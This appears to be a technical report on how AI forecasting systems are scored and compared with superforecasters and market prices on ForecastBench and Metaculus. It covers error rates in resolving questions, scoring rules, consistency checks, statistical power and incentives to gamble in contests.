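Language models with web access can do this much faster. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used the search service Perplexity to verify the answers to 2,621 questions generated from news articles, and reported an error rate below 5% in its own testing. The later paper on pitfalls, which has two of the same authors, gives an error rate of 1% to 5%.

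Bosse and colleagues tested a more elaborate system in January 2026. Three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with different instructions, resolved each question separately. If they didn't all agree, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 chose the final answer. The three disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%). When two of them agreed, the Opus agent chose their answer 74% of the time.

The system made four errors on the random sample of 100 questions, judged against the expert's answers. It recorded one yes that should have been no, one no that should have been yes, and an answer for two questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues put the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. (The estimate is above 4% because their method adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the sample, giving 5/102.) The interval is too wide to show whether the system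 is better or worse than the one from 2024, and the expert may have made mistakes too.

The system was especially poor at recognising questions with no valid answer. It annulled five of the 1,499, all based on Opus's output. The Gemini agents would have annulled none. If the expert's rate of three in 100 holds for the whole set, about 45 questions should have been annulled, so roughly 40 have invalid recorded outcomes.

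One question, for example, was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The agents looked in January. Gemini opened the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the period, and gave an answer, although the update might not have added a grant. With one set of instructions, Opus recognised that the current page was not enough to settle the question, and with another it found copies of the page that an internet archive had saved during the period.

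Proving that something did not happen is also difficult. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would know, so a lack of news is enough to resolve that question as no. But a lack of search results is very weak evidence that an obscure administrative decision was not made. The Gemini agents got one such question wrong, on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The answer was in a database, and most agents of the time struggled with search forms, pages that load more data after a click, and long PDF documents. Agents that miss evidence will tend to wrongly resolve questions as no, although of the two reversed outcomes in the sample, one changed from yes to no and the other from no to yes.

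Adding more agents helps only if they make different mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, whose instructions differed, on 100 or more. Changing the instructions therefore produced more disagreements that could reveal errors, but three copies of one model can still all miss the same database. A builder with limited time could have a person check the disputed questions and a random sample of the unanimous ones, to estimate how many of the unanimous answers are wrong.

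### What wrong outcomes do to scores

Recording even a small share of outcomes wrongly adds noise, and under the log score it can also reward a forecaster for being less honest. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.99, but the organisers record the wrong outcome 5% of the time. The chance of a recorded yes is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.94. An honest forecaster who says 0.99 has an expected penalty (the log score without its minus sign, so lower is better) of 0.28, while one who says 0.91 has an expected penalty of 0.23.

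Near-certain events may be rare in a benchmark, so Paleka and colleagues worked out the effect when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let η be the share of outcomes that are recorded wrongly, with errors equally likely on every question. A forecaster who always reports the true probability has an expected penalty of

½ + η

A more cautious forecaster also knows the true probabilities but never goes below some limit t or above 1 − t. A true probability of 0.02 becomes t, for example, and one of 0.4 stays as it is. The expected penalty is now

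½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − log(1 − t)

To find the best limit, set the derivative with respect to t equal to zero. This gives 1/(1 − t) = 1 + 2η, and so

t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

Putting this back into the formula gives a penalty of ½ − η + log(1 + 2η), which is lower than the honest forecaster's for any error rate η between zero and one half.

| Share of wrong outcomes (η) | Best limit (t) | Penalty, honest | Penalty, cautious |
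|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.520 | 0.519 |
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.600 | 0.582 |

With 5% of outcomes recorded wrong, the best policy of this kind is to keep every forecast between about 0.09 and 0.91. A forecaster who always reports the true probability gets a penalty 0.005 per question higher than one who follows this policy. A forecaster who knew the error rate could lower the penalty further, to about 0.543, by reporting the probability of a recorded yes, which is 0.05 + 0.9p.

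The log score still works as intended, but it rewards predictions of what the organisers will record rather than what will happen. A developer who tunes a system on such a benchmark may train it never to be very confident, which would make it less useful to anyone who needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a 9% risk.

Only two of the four errors in the sample from Bosse and colleagues reversed an outcome, so 0.02 may be a fairer value of η for their system than 0.05, which would reduce the gain from caution to less than 0.001. Errors are probably also less common on questions with an obvious answer, where they would penalize confident forecasters most. Still, one reversed outcome gives a forecast of 0.99 a penalty of 4.61, and in a set of a few hundred questions two or three of these can decide a close ranking.

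Forecasters have much less reason to be cautious under the Brier score. Under the same assumptions, with 5% of outcomes recorded wrongly, an honest forecaster could improve their score by less than 0.001 by adjusting for the errors. But the errors would raise a perfect forecaster's score from 0.167 to 0.183, an increase nearly as large as the gap of 0.02 between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters on ForecastBench. Forecasters who answer the same questions face the same errors, so comparing them is safer than comparing scores across question sets that different people or programs resolved.

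### Outcomes that are years away

Decisions about infrastructure, climate policy or AI regulation depend on what happens over years or decades, and the models that forecast these outcomes are obsolete before the outcomes are known. Researchers have tried two substitutes for them.

ForecastBench provisionally scores open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues argue that this gives a good estimate because crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. If f is the forecast and m is the market's probability, the provisional score is (f − m)². The expected final score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. If m equals p, the expected final score exceeds the provisional score by p(1 − p), which is the same for every forecaster. The provisional scores then rank forecasters correctly but make them all look too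 good.

When the market is wrong, the ranking can be too. Suppose the price is 0.6, one forecaster says 0.6 and another says 0.9. Their provisional scores are 0 and 0.09. If the event happens, their final scores are 0.16 and 0.01, and the order reverses. The method can't reward a forecaster for being more accurate than the market, the ability that would make an AI forecaster most valuable.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the prices are. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that the price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.077 over 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions. The price ten days earlier scored 0.084. These are good scores, but about half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so many were nearly settled already. All of them also resolved within about two years of the benchmark's launch, so the scores are weak evidence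 of how accurate prices are for events in 2035. The substitute is most needed for such distant questions, but their prices are likely to be less accurate because traders have less reason to correct an error if their money will be tied up for years.

### Checking forecasts against one another

The second substitute, which needs no market, is to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that a candidate will win and 0.7 that someone else will, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and this is clear before the election. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The checks covered negated questions, paraphrases, quantities that can only rise over time, and Bayes' rule, which relates conditional probabilities to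 one another. Both models contradicted themselves even on simple negations.

Paleka, Sudhir and their co-authors extended this to ten checks and measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will trade at those prices. The trader sells the forecaster a one-dollar contract on each party for $1.20 in total and pays out at most one dollar, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. The researchers' formula gives smaller profits because it assumes that prices move as people trade. They count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is equivalent to giving two opposite outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6.

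They then tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. Their forecasters used eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. One set of questions came from Metaculus and Manifold and the other from news articles, and all had known answers. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score for some of the checks. A value near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were reliably less accurate.

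| Check | What should hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditions | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
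| Disjunction | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best, and its result also held under a second measure of inconsistency (0.87 and 0.69), so it is probably not due to chance from trying ten checks. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the negation check tended to be slightly more accurate, even though negation is the most familiar test of consistency.

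Some checks are uninformative because a forecaster can pass them while knowing nothing. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. It fails the conditional check, because it gives 0.5 for both events happening together when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Passing that check takes some grasp of how events are related.

Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so even a correlation of 0.92 doesn't show that consistency makes forecasters accurate. Error rates on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined checks predicted accuracy somewhat better than the exam did, but with so few forecasters the difference is uncertain.

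An experiment gives a further reason for doubt. The researchers built a forecaster on GPT-4o mini that generated related questions, answered them, and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. If a leaderboard ranked forecasters by consistency, developers could raise their scores this way without improving their forecasts.

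The forecasters in this study had no search tools, and the best agents of 2026 are far more accurate, so the correlations need retesting. The researchers published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone who records a model's answers now can compare its consistency with its accuracy once the outcomes are known. Until then, an evaluator can reasonably distrust a long-range forecaster that fails the conditional check, but passing it is weak evidence of accuracy.

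## Scoring forecasters and knowing when a difference is real

Once the outcomes are known, the organisers have to turn thousands of forecasts into a ranking. Two reasonable scoring methods can rank the same forecasters differently, and a clear lead under either may be due to luck.

### What an average hides

Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 questions on events with a base rate of 50% and 50 on rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who reports these base rates has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. The table compares this forecaster with two others who each improve on one group. The log penalties are this report's addition and assume that the last forecaster reaches a Brier score of 0.15 by giving honest probabilities of 0.82 or 0.18.

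| Forecaster | Brier, even questions | Brier, rare events | Average Brier | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 | 0.446 |
| Perfect on rare events, base rate on the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| Better on even questions, base rate on the rest | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 | 0.338 |

Someone who could foresee every pandemic or coup would be far more useful than someone with a moderate edge on close elections, but the Brier score rewards the election forecaster much more. Rare events contribute so little to the average that forecasting them perfectly improves it by only 0.024. The log score rewards the two forecasters almost equally.

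Both rankings also depend on the mix of questions. The rare-event forecaster would lead under the log score if 53 of the 100 questions were about rare events, but would need 68 such questions to lead under the Brier score.

A perfect Brier score of zero requires knowing every outcome in advance, which may be impossible. If nothing distinguishes the 5% of events that happen from the rest beforehand, the best possible expected score is 0.0475, and a score of zero suggests luck or leaked answers. A benchmark's builder can report scores separately for each kind of question, but each score then rests on fewer questions and is noisier.

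### Calibration and the hundred cardinals

A forecaster can look badly calibrated while knowing more than others. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 becomes pope.

A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the front-runners wins. So 20% of the 10% forecasts come true, and none of the 0.5% forecasts do. A calibration check therefore favours the forecaster who knew nothing about the candidates.

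The informed forecaster does better on both the Brier score and the log score. The average Brier score is 0.0085 rather than 0.0099, and the average log penalty is 0.032 rather than 0.056. The informed forecaster may not even be miscalibrated. Five forecasts of 10% imply that one of the five front-runners will win about half the time. That might be true over many conclaves, but it can't be checked with a single conclave, in which either one of them wins or none does.

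Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. If a system leads on all three, they recommend also reporting its information advantage over other forecasters, for example as market profits. With several measures, a developer can advertise whichever looks best, so the organisers need to name the main one before they see any results.

### Forecasters who answered different questions

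Average scores are hard to compare when forecasters answered different questions. This is usually the case on ForecastBench, where the superforecasters answered questions only once, in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds state in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the newest models share no questions with the superforecasters.

ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty:

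adjusted score = (f − o)² − d

Here f is the forecast, o is the outcome and d is the difficulty. For a market question on the Tournament leaderboard, d is the market's squared error, (m − o)², where m is the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.85 when the market price is 0.9, another gives 0.7 on a different question when the price is 0.6, and both events happen.

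| | Forecast of 0.85 | Forecast of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| Market's Brier score (difficulty) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Adjusted score | +0.0125 | −0.07 |

The forecast of 0.7 has the worse Brier score but the better adjusted score, because it improved on the market.

After averaging, ForecastBench adds back a constant, the average difficulty of all the questions, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score. Dominus reproduced the calculation for the superforecasters, who scored 0.0830 on 57 resolved market questions, while the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score was the difference, −0.0173. Adding the constant, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, gives 0.0596.

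Dataset questions have no market price, so the software estimates their difficulty from the forecasts themselves. It uses a two-way fixed effects model, in which each score is a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + noise

The software finds the forecaster and question effects that together best fit all the scores. If every model did badly on a question, the software attributes this to the question. Forecasters with no questions in common can then be compared through others who answered some of the same questions as each of them. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the same older model by 0.02 on the 2026 questions. The superforecasters are then estimated to be better than the new model by 0.01.

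This works only if the older model was equally good on both occasions, but a model's knowledge gets out of date. If the older model had become 0.01 worse by 2026, the new model's true advantage over the older model's 2024 performance would be only 0.01, and the superforecasters' lead would be 0.02. ForecastBench limits this error by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

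The method also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. Dominus tested this on the market questions and found that for each one-unit rise in the market's squared error, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. Subtracting the market's full error therefore makes forecasters look better than they are if they happened to get questions on which the market had large errors. This hardly affected the superforecasters, whose expected score changed by 0.0006 when their questions were reweighted to match the full pool, using the profile of strong forecasters.

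According to Dominus's account of the Forecasting Research Institute's technical report, the institute also tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. This is good evidence that the adjustment helps, but a simulation includes only the complications its designers thought of. Good Judgment calls the method a serious attempt at a real problem but objects that the comparison remains partly an extrapolation. Bastani and colleagues caution that rankings become less certain as the overlap between forecasters shrinks.

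Subtracting the market's error does not turn the Brier score into a separate test of whether a forecaster adds anything to the market. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, points out that when everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction changes every average by the same amount. The order stays exactly as it was, and a model that copied the price can still come first among weaker ones. (Vaticinus develops forecasting systems.)

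### The Brier Index

ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), because few people can interpret squared probabilities. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain that an index of 70.6 is the score of someone who always says 70.6% for events that happen and 29.4% for those that don't. The index differs from the percentage of correct answers, because a forecaster who always says 51% for events that happen and 49% for those that don't is on the right side every time but has an index of only 51.

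The post originally described the index as strictly proper, an error corrected in March 2026 after two readers pointed it out. On a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |f − o|), so someone who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect 58 points by reporting 0.7 and 70 by reporting 1. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the best report is already very close to the honest one. ForecastBench averages over hundreds of questions before converting the score, so the index and the adjusted Brier score produce the same ranking.

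The published index also drifts over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed. The average difficulty of the pool had risen by 37%, which increased the constant ForecastBench adds back. Index values are therefore comparable between entries on the same day, but not between April and August.

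Changing the scale also changes predictions of progress, because a straight line in Brier scores becomes a curve in the index. The same data implied that AI would reach parity with superforecasters in March 2027 on one scale and May 2027 on the other. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity before either date, but within both uncertainty ranges.

### Scores relative to other forecasters

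Metaculus adjusts for difficulty by comparing forecasters with one another. Its peer score, defined in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, starts from the log score. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened,

peer score = 100 × (log p − average log p of the other forecasters)

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and it happens. Their peer scores are +37.9, −5.3 and −32.6. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so the least wrong forecaster gets a positive score even on a question everyone found hard.

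The disadvantage of a peer score is that it depends on who else took part. If a hundred weak bots joined a tournament, every good forecaster's score would rise. A head-to-head score avoids this by comparing only two forecasters, on questions that both answered. It is 100 times the difference between their log scores. A forecaster who said 0.8 beats one who said 0.7 by 13 points if the event happens and loses by 41 if it does not.

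The two methods can rank the same bot very differently. In September 2024, during its first tournament for bots, Metaculus found that one of its own bots ranked 40th by peer score among bots but first by head-to-head score against the Pros. Part of the gap came from one question, on which the bot gave "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, while the median bot forecast was 62%. "Rockstar" won and the bot lost 383 points, but the Pros had not answered that question, so it did not affect the head-to-head score. Metaculus attributes most such differences in ranking to noise.

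Metaculus's continuously updated leaderboard combines head-to-head scores into one skill score for each model, with GPT-4o fixed at zero. It counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast, for the same reason that ForecastBench drops old models from its difficulty estimates.

### When to publish a ranking

ForecastBench's organisers begin resolving a new system's forecasts after 14 days but wait until day 50 to rank it, because their analysis showed that a reliable estimate needs about 50 days of results. By then, according to Dominus's summary, the rankings on market questions have settled to a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and around 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there. The wait removes the most extreme early results, but the difference between third and eighth place is still weak evidence that one system is better. The wait also doesn't correct for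 events that affect many questions at once, since a single war or market crash in those 50 days may decide dozens of them.

An early ranking can be biased as well as noisy. Metaculus imagines a ten-year tournament with 100 questions of the form "Will X happen before 2034?", each with a 20% chance of a yes spread evenly over the decade. After a year, about two questions have resolved, both as yes, because none can resolve as no until the end. On these two, a perfect forecaster who said 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, while an optimist who said 50% has a better score of 0.25. The optimist leads for years, but when all 100 questions have resolved, the perfect forecaster wins with a score of 0.16 against the optimist's 0.25.

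The remedy is to leave a question off the leaderboard until its scheduled date, even if the answer is already known, which delays the results further. Metaculus instead averages each score on its main site over a question's full planned duration and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. This preserves the incentive to be honest but gives people puzzlingly small rewards for being right early.

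Metaculus ranks bots by total score, not average, so the ranking partly measures how many questions a bot answers. In the spring 2026 tournament, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but ranked 41st and 21st because they had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Ranking by total score does guard against a lucky run on a few questions.

### How many questions it takes

The most precise way to compare two forecasters is to give them the same questions and take the difference between their scores on each one. If the differences have a standard deviation s, the number of independent questions needed to detect a true average gap g is

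n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap when it exists (the power). If s = 0.15 and the gap is 0.01 Brier points, then n = 2.8² × 0.0225 / 0.0001, or about 1,760 questions. Halving the gap would quadruple n. The 0.15 is assumed for illustration, and evaluators should replace it with the figure from their own data.

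Questions are rarely independent. If they come in groups of k, and the differences within a group have a correlation r, the required number is larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)r

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 (unrelated to the 2.8 in the calculation above), so the evaluator now needs about 4,900 questions. The next table uses the same illustrative values to show the smallest gap that a benchmark of a given size would detect 80% of the time.

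| Questions | Smallest gap, independent questions | Smallest gap, groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.070 |
| 300 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| 500 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| 1,760 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The best models on ForecastBench had been improving by about 0.016 points a year. On these assumptions, even a test with 500 fully independent questions would often fail to detect a year's progress.

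Forecasters can be compared using far fewer questions if they all answer the same ones. Suppose each forecaster's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and pairing reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.15. If the two forecasters answered different questions, with no adjustment for difficulty, each would need to answer about 9,800 to detect the same gap of 0.01. A good difficulty adjustment would lower that number, but not to the number needed with shared questions.

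Results from Metaculus show that these numbers are realistic. In spring 2026 the Pro team beat the bot team by 1.25 points per question on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 in favour of the Pros to 2.37 in favour of the bots. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. Metaculus would need around 1,650 questions to detect a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power, which would take more than five years at three tournaments a year with 99 shared questions each.

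A comparison this small can detect only large gaps. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros' lead of 20 points on 93 questions was clear. But in Metaculus' report on the last quarter of 2024, a lead of 8.9 points on 96 weighted questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). A result like the one from spring 2026 therefore means the test could not separate the teams. Metaculus points out that such a result does not show they were equally good.

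The calculation above assumes that average scores vary in a regular way, but log scores occasionally include huge errors. Metaculus compared the standard t-test with bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the observed scores to see how much their average varies, and chose the t-test. The two methods agreed fairly well on larger samples. For a bot with only five weighted questions, the t-test gave an interval from −115 to 130, while bootstrapping gave −4 to 10. Bootstrapping only reuses observed scores, so it can't account for a very bad score that hasn't occurred yet.

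A ranking of many forecasters can be stable overall even when those ranked next to each other can't be reliably told apart. Vaticinus split the questions in each of 25 ForecastBench rounds into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence about the order at the top, because the field included very weak models, which are easy to separate from strong ones, and both halves covered the same weeks of news. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* provides better evidence about the top. The average scores of its top ten bots ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, a smaller spread than the width of their 95% intervals, which was about 8.5 points.

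### Questions that rise and fall together

Metaculus asked 15 questions, each about whether mpox, a viral disease, would reach a particular country by the start of 2025. They largely depend on a single development, like the four questions about one hurricane season, so together they contain more information than one question but much less than 15 unrelated ones.

Metaculus therefore gives related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each has a weight of

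log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions count for 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. A group of ten counts for 3.1, and 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship count for about six. Under the formula for correlated groups above, the total for ten questions is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.24 within the group, close to the illustrative 0.2. When Metaculus repeats a question, the second appearance gets half weight and the third gets one-third weight.

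The weights changed the rankings noticeably in the 2024 tournament. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms together counted as only one and a half. Another fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Reweighting should have little effect on a reliable ranking, so these changes are evidence that the ranking depended heavily on luck.

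Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are partly subjective and don't capture every connection between questions. A formula can account for the overlap among 15 questions about mpox, but it is much harder to notice in advance that questions on student loans, tariffs and vaccine policy all depend on the same election.

### Why contests reward gambling

Hidden common causes also give competitors a reason to be dishonest. Paleka and colleagues show this with a fair coin that nobody can see. If it lands heads, every question in the contest has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and if it lands tails, the chance is one-third. The honest forecast is therefore always one half. One gambler instead always says two-thirds, as if the coin had landed heads, and another always says one-third. The table gives their expected log scores per question, where closer to zero is better.

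| Forecast | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best score on average but almost never finishes first, because there is always a gambler who guessed the coin flip correctly. In a contest with 100 questions, the honest forecaster wins about 4% of the time. Adding questions lowers that rate further, since they all depend on the same coin flip.

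The log score is strictly proper, so the problem comes from rewarding rank. Prize rules can have a similar effect. Metaculus pays each competitor in proportion to the square of their total peer score, and nothing if the total is negative. In the coin contest, the honest forecaster would expect 5.9 peer points per question, the lucky gambler 14.4, and the unlucky one −20.3. Under the Metaculus rule, the lucky gambler would get about 86% of the prize money and the honest forecaster 14%. Before the coin lands, each gambler can expect 43%, three times as much as the honest forecaster. Metaculus describes its rule as essentially proper for a large enough number of independent questions, but none of the questions in this contest are independent.

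A national election can act like a coin flip that affects many questions at once. In September 2024, an honest forecaster of American policy in 2025 had to average over two possible presidents. A forecaster who assumed one winner had a roughly even chance of an outstanding score on dozens of questions.

People do respond to these incentives. The winner of a 2022 contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" and looked for answers that few competitors had given, since a correct guess that many others share doesn't win a contest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, had identified the same incentive in tournaments that pay only the top few. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that counting someone's top-ten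 finishes also rewards overconfidence. Its author did very well on a dozen questions by forecasting about 20% on many of them when the crowd said 40%, and admits it was lucky that none of the events happened.

It is unclear whether AI forecasters gamble in this way. Paleka and colleagues doubted that the models of early 2025 were consistent enough to base their answers to many questions on a single bet. But the same effect can occur without anyone intending it. If developers enter many systems with different biases, the system whose bias happens to match that season's events will come first.

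### Hundreds of entries at once

The more systems a leaderboard includes, the more luck is likely to have helped the winner. Suppose 100 equally good systems answer 500 questions each, and each system's average score has an independent random error of 0.0067 (the illustrative standard deviation of 0.15 divided by √500). The winner would score about 0.017 points better than its true level, which is as much as a year of progress on ForecastBench. Real systems make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the winner's score is still likely to be too good.

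Dominus tested whether the market forecasts of each of 527 ForecastBench entries were better or worse than the market price. Without correction for multiple testing, 437 entries were significantly worse, and two, an entry from the forecasting company Cassi and the superforecasters' median, were significantly better. Even if none of the 90 entries that weren't significantly worse had any advantage over the market, about two of them would look significantly better by chance.

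Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the k-th smallest to be at most 0.05 × k / 527. A single entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as beating the market. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017, so neither qualified. In the other direction, 442 entries were worse than the market.

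The conclusion depends on how one groups the tests. Dominus tested for better entries and worse entries separately. If the procedure had covered both together, the hundreds of clearly worse entries would have relaxed the threshold to about 0.04, and both entries would have passed. Dominus also resampled questions one at a time, which ignores the correlations between them and makes the p-values too small.

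Dominus argues that both entries should get an uncorrected test because other people had named them weeks earlier. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out after seeing it near the top of the same leaderboard, which was based on mostly the same data.

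### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest way to avoid mistaking luck for skill is to select forecasters on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus picks its bot team using only questions that the Pros did not answer, then makes a single comparison between the team's combined forecast and the Pros'. Any luck that helped a bot get selected doesn't carry over to the comparison, unless outcomes in the two sets share a common cause. In spring 2026, selection used two-thirds of the questions, and the comparison does not measure any individual bot's performance.

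To identify forecasters who score well by gambling, Paleka and colleagues suggest testing them over several separate periods. A forecaster whose score depends on a single 50-50 bet in each period has a one in two chance of scoring very well once, but only a one in 16 chance of doing so four times in a row. Each period needs its own forecast date as well as its own outcomes, or the same upcoming election will affect the results in every period. Testing over four live periods may take more than a year, and the model will be obsolete by then. Backtesting over four past periods takes only an afternoon, but it brings back the risk that information about the outcomes has leaked to the model.

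Organisers can also commit to a scoring method before collecting any data. Metaculus recommends this because, once the results are in, someone can usually find a method that favours the side they prefer. However, a strict commitment also stops organisers from fixing mistakes. ForecastBench changed its headline measure in March 2026 and had to correct its description of the new one almost immediately. A commitment should therefore allow corrections, with results reported under both the old and the new method.

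More questions would help with nearly every difficulty in comparing forecasters. Adding them is cheap when comparing AI systems with each other, but comparisons with humans are limited by the supply of human forecasts. Metaculus pays ten Pros to answer about 100 questions each season, so answering the 1,650 needed to distinguish a gap like the one from spring 2026 from chance would require paying them for more than 16 seasons. An organiser with a fixed budget could learn more from the same number of human forecasts by choosing unrelated questions, since a second question about the same election adds little information.

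## Comparing AI with expert forecasters and market prices

Two organisations regularly compare AI systems with top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute does this on ForecastBench, using superforecasters' answers from 2024 as a fixed reference. Metaculus pays Pro forecasters to answer the same questions as bots. The human forecasters were clearly ahead in both comparisons in 2025. By the summer of 2026 neither organisation could detect a difference, and people in the field now disagree about whether that means AI systems forecast as well as the top humans.

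### ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026

The superforecasters' round took place in July 2024 and lasted nine days. Karger and colleagues gave each of the 39 participants 20 random questions from a set of 200 to answer alone. Roughly halfway through, the participants could start to read one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss them, and take on more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the median became the superforecasters' answer. (Twenty questions each would have produced only about four forecasts per question, so around half of the forecasts probably came from people who volunteered for more.)

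The best language model in that round was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for forecasts up to 180 days ahead.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the market price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
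| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the market price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Superforecasters beat the best model by 0.026 (p < 0.001). Claude did better than the public on dataset questions but worse on market questions, even when its prompt included the market price.

Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead of GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101. These scores are adjusted for difficulty, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. But within a year the public's median forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own and other people's research. A linear trend fitted to the models' scores reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

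In July 2026, four months before the central estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It tested whether each of four AI entries was less accurate than the superforecasters, and reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The superforecasters still ranked first in the institute's overall table, but on market questions alone, Cassi and one anonymous entry scored better than they did. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

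Cassi's system breaks a question into subquestions, searches for recent material on each, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and has several models make a forecast. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

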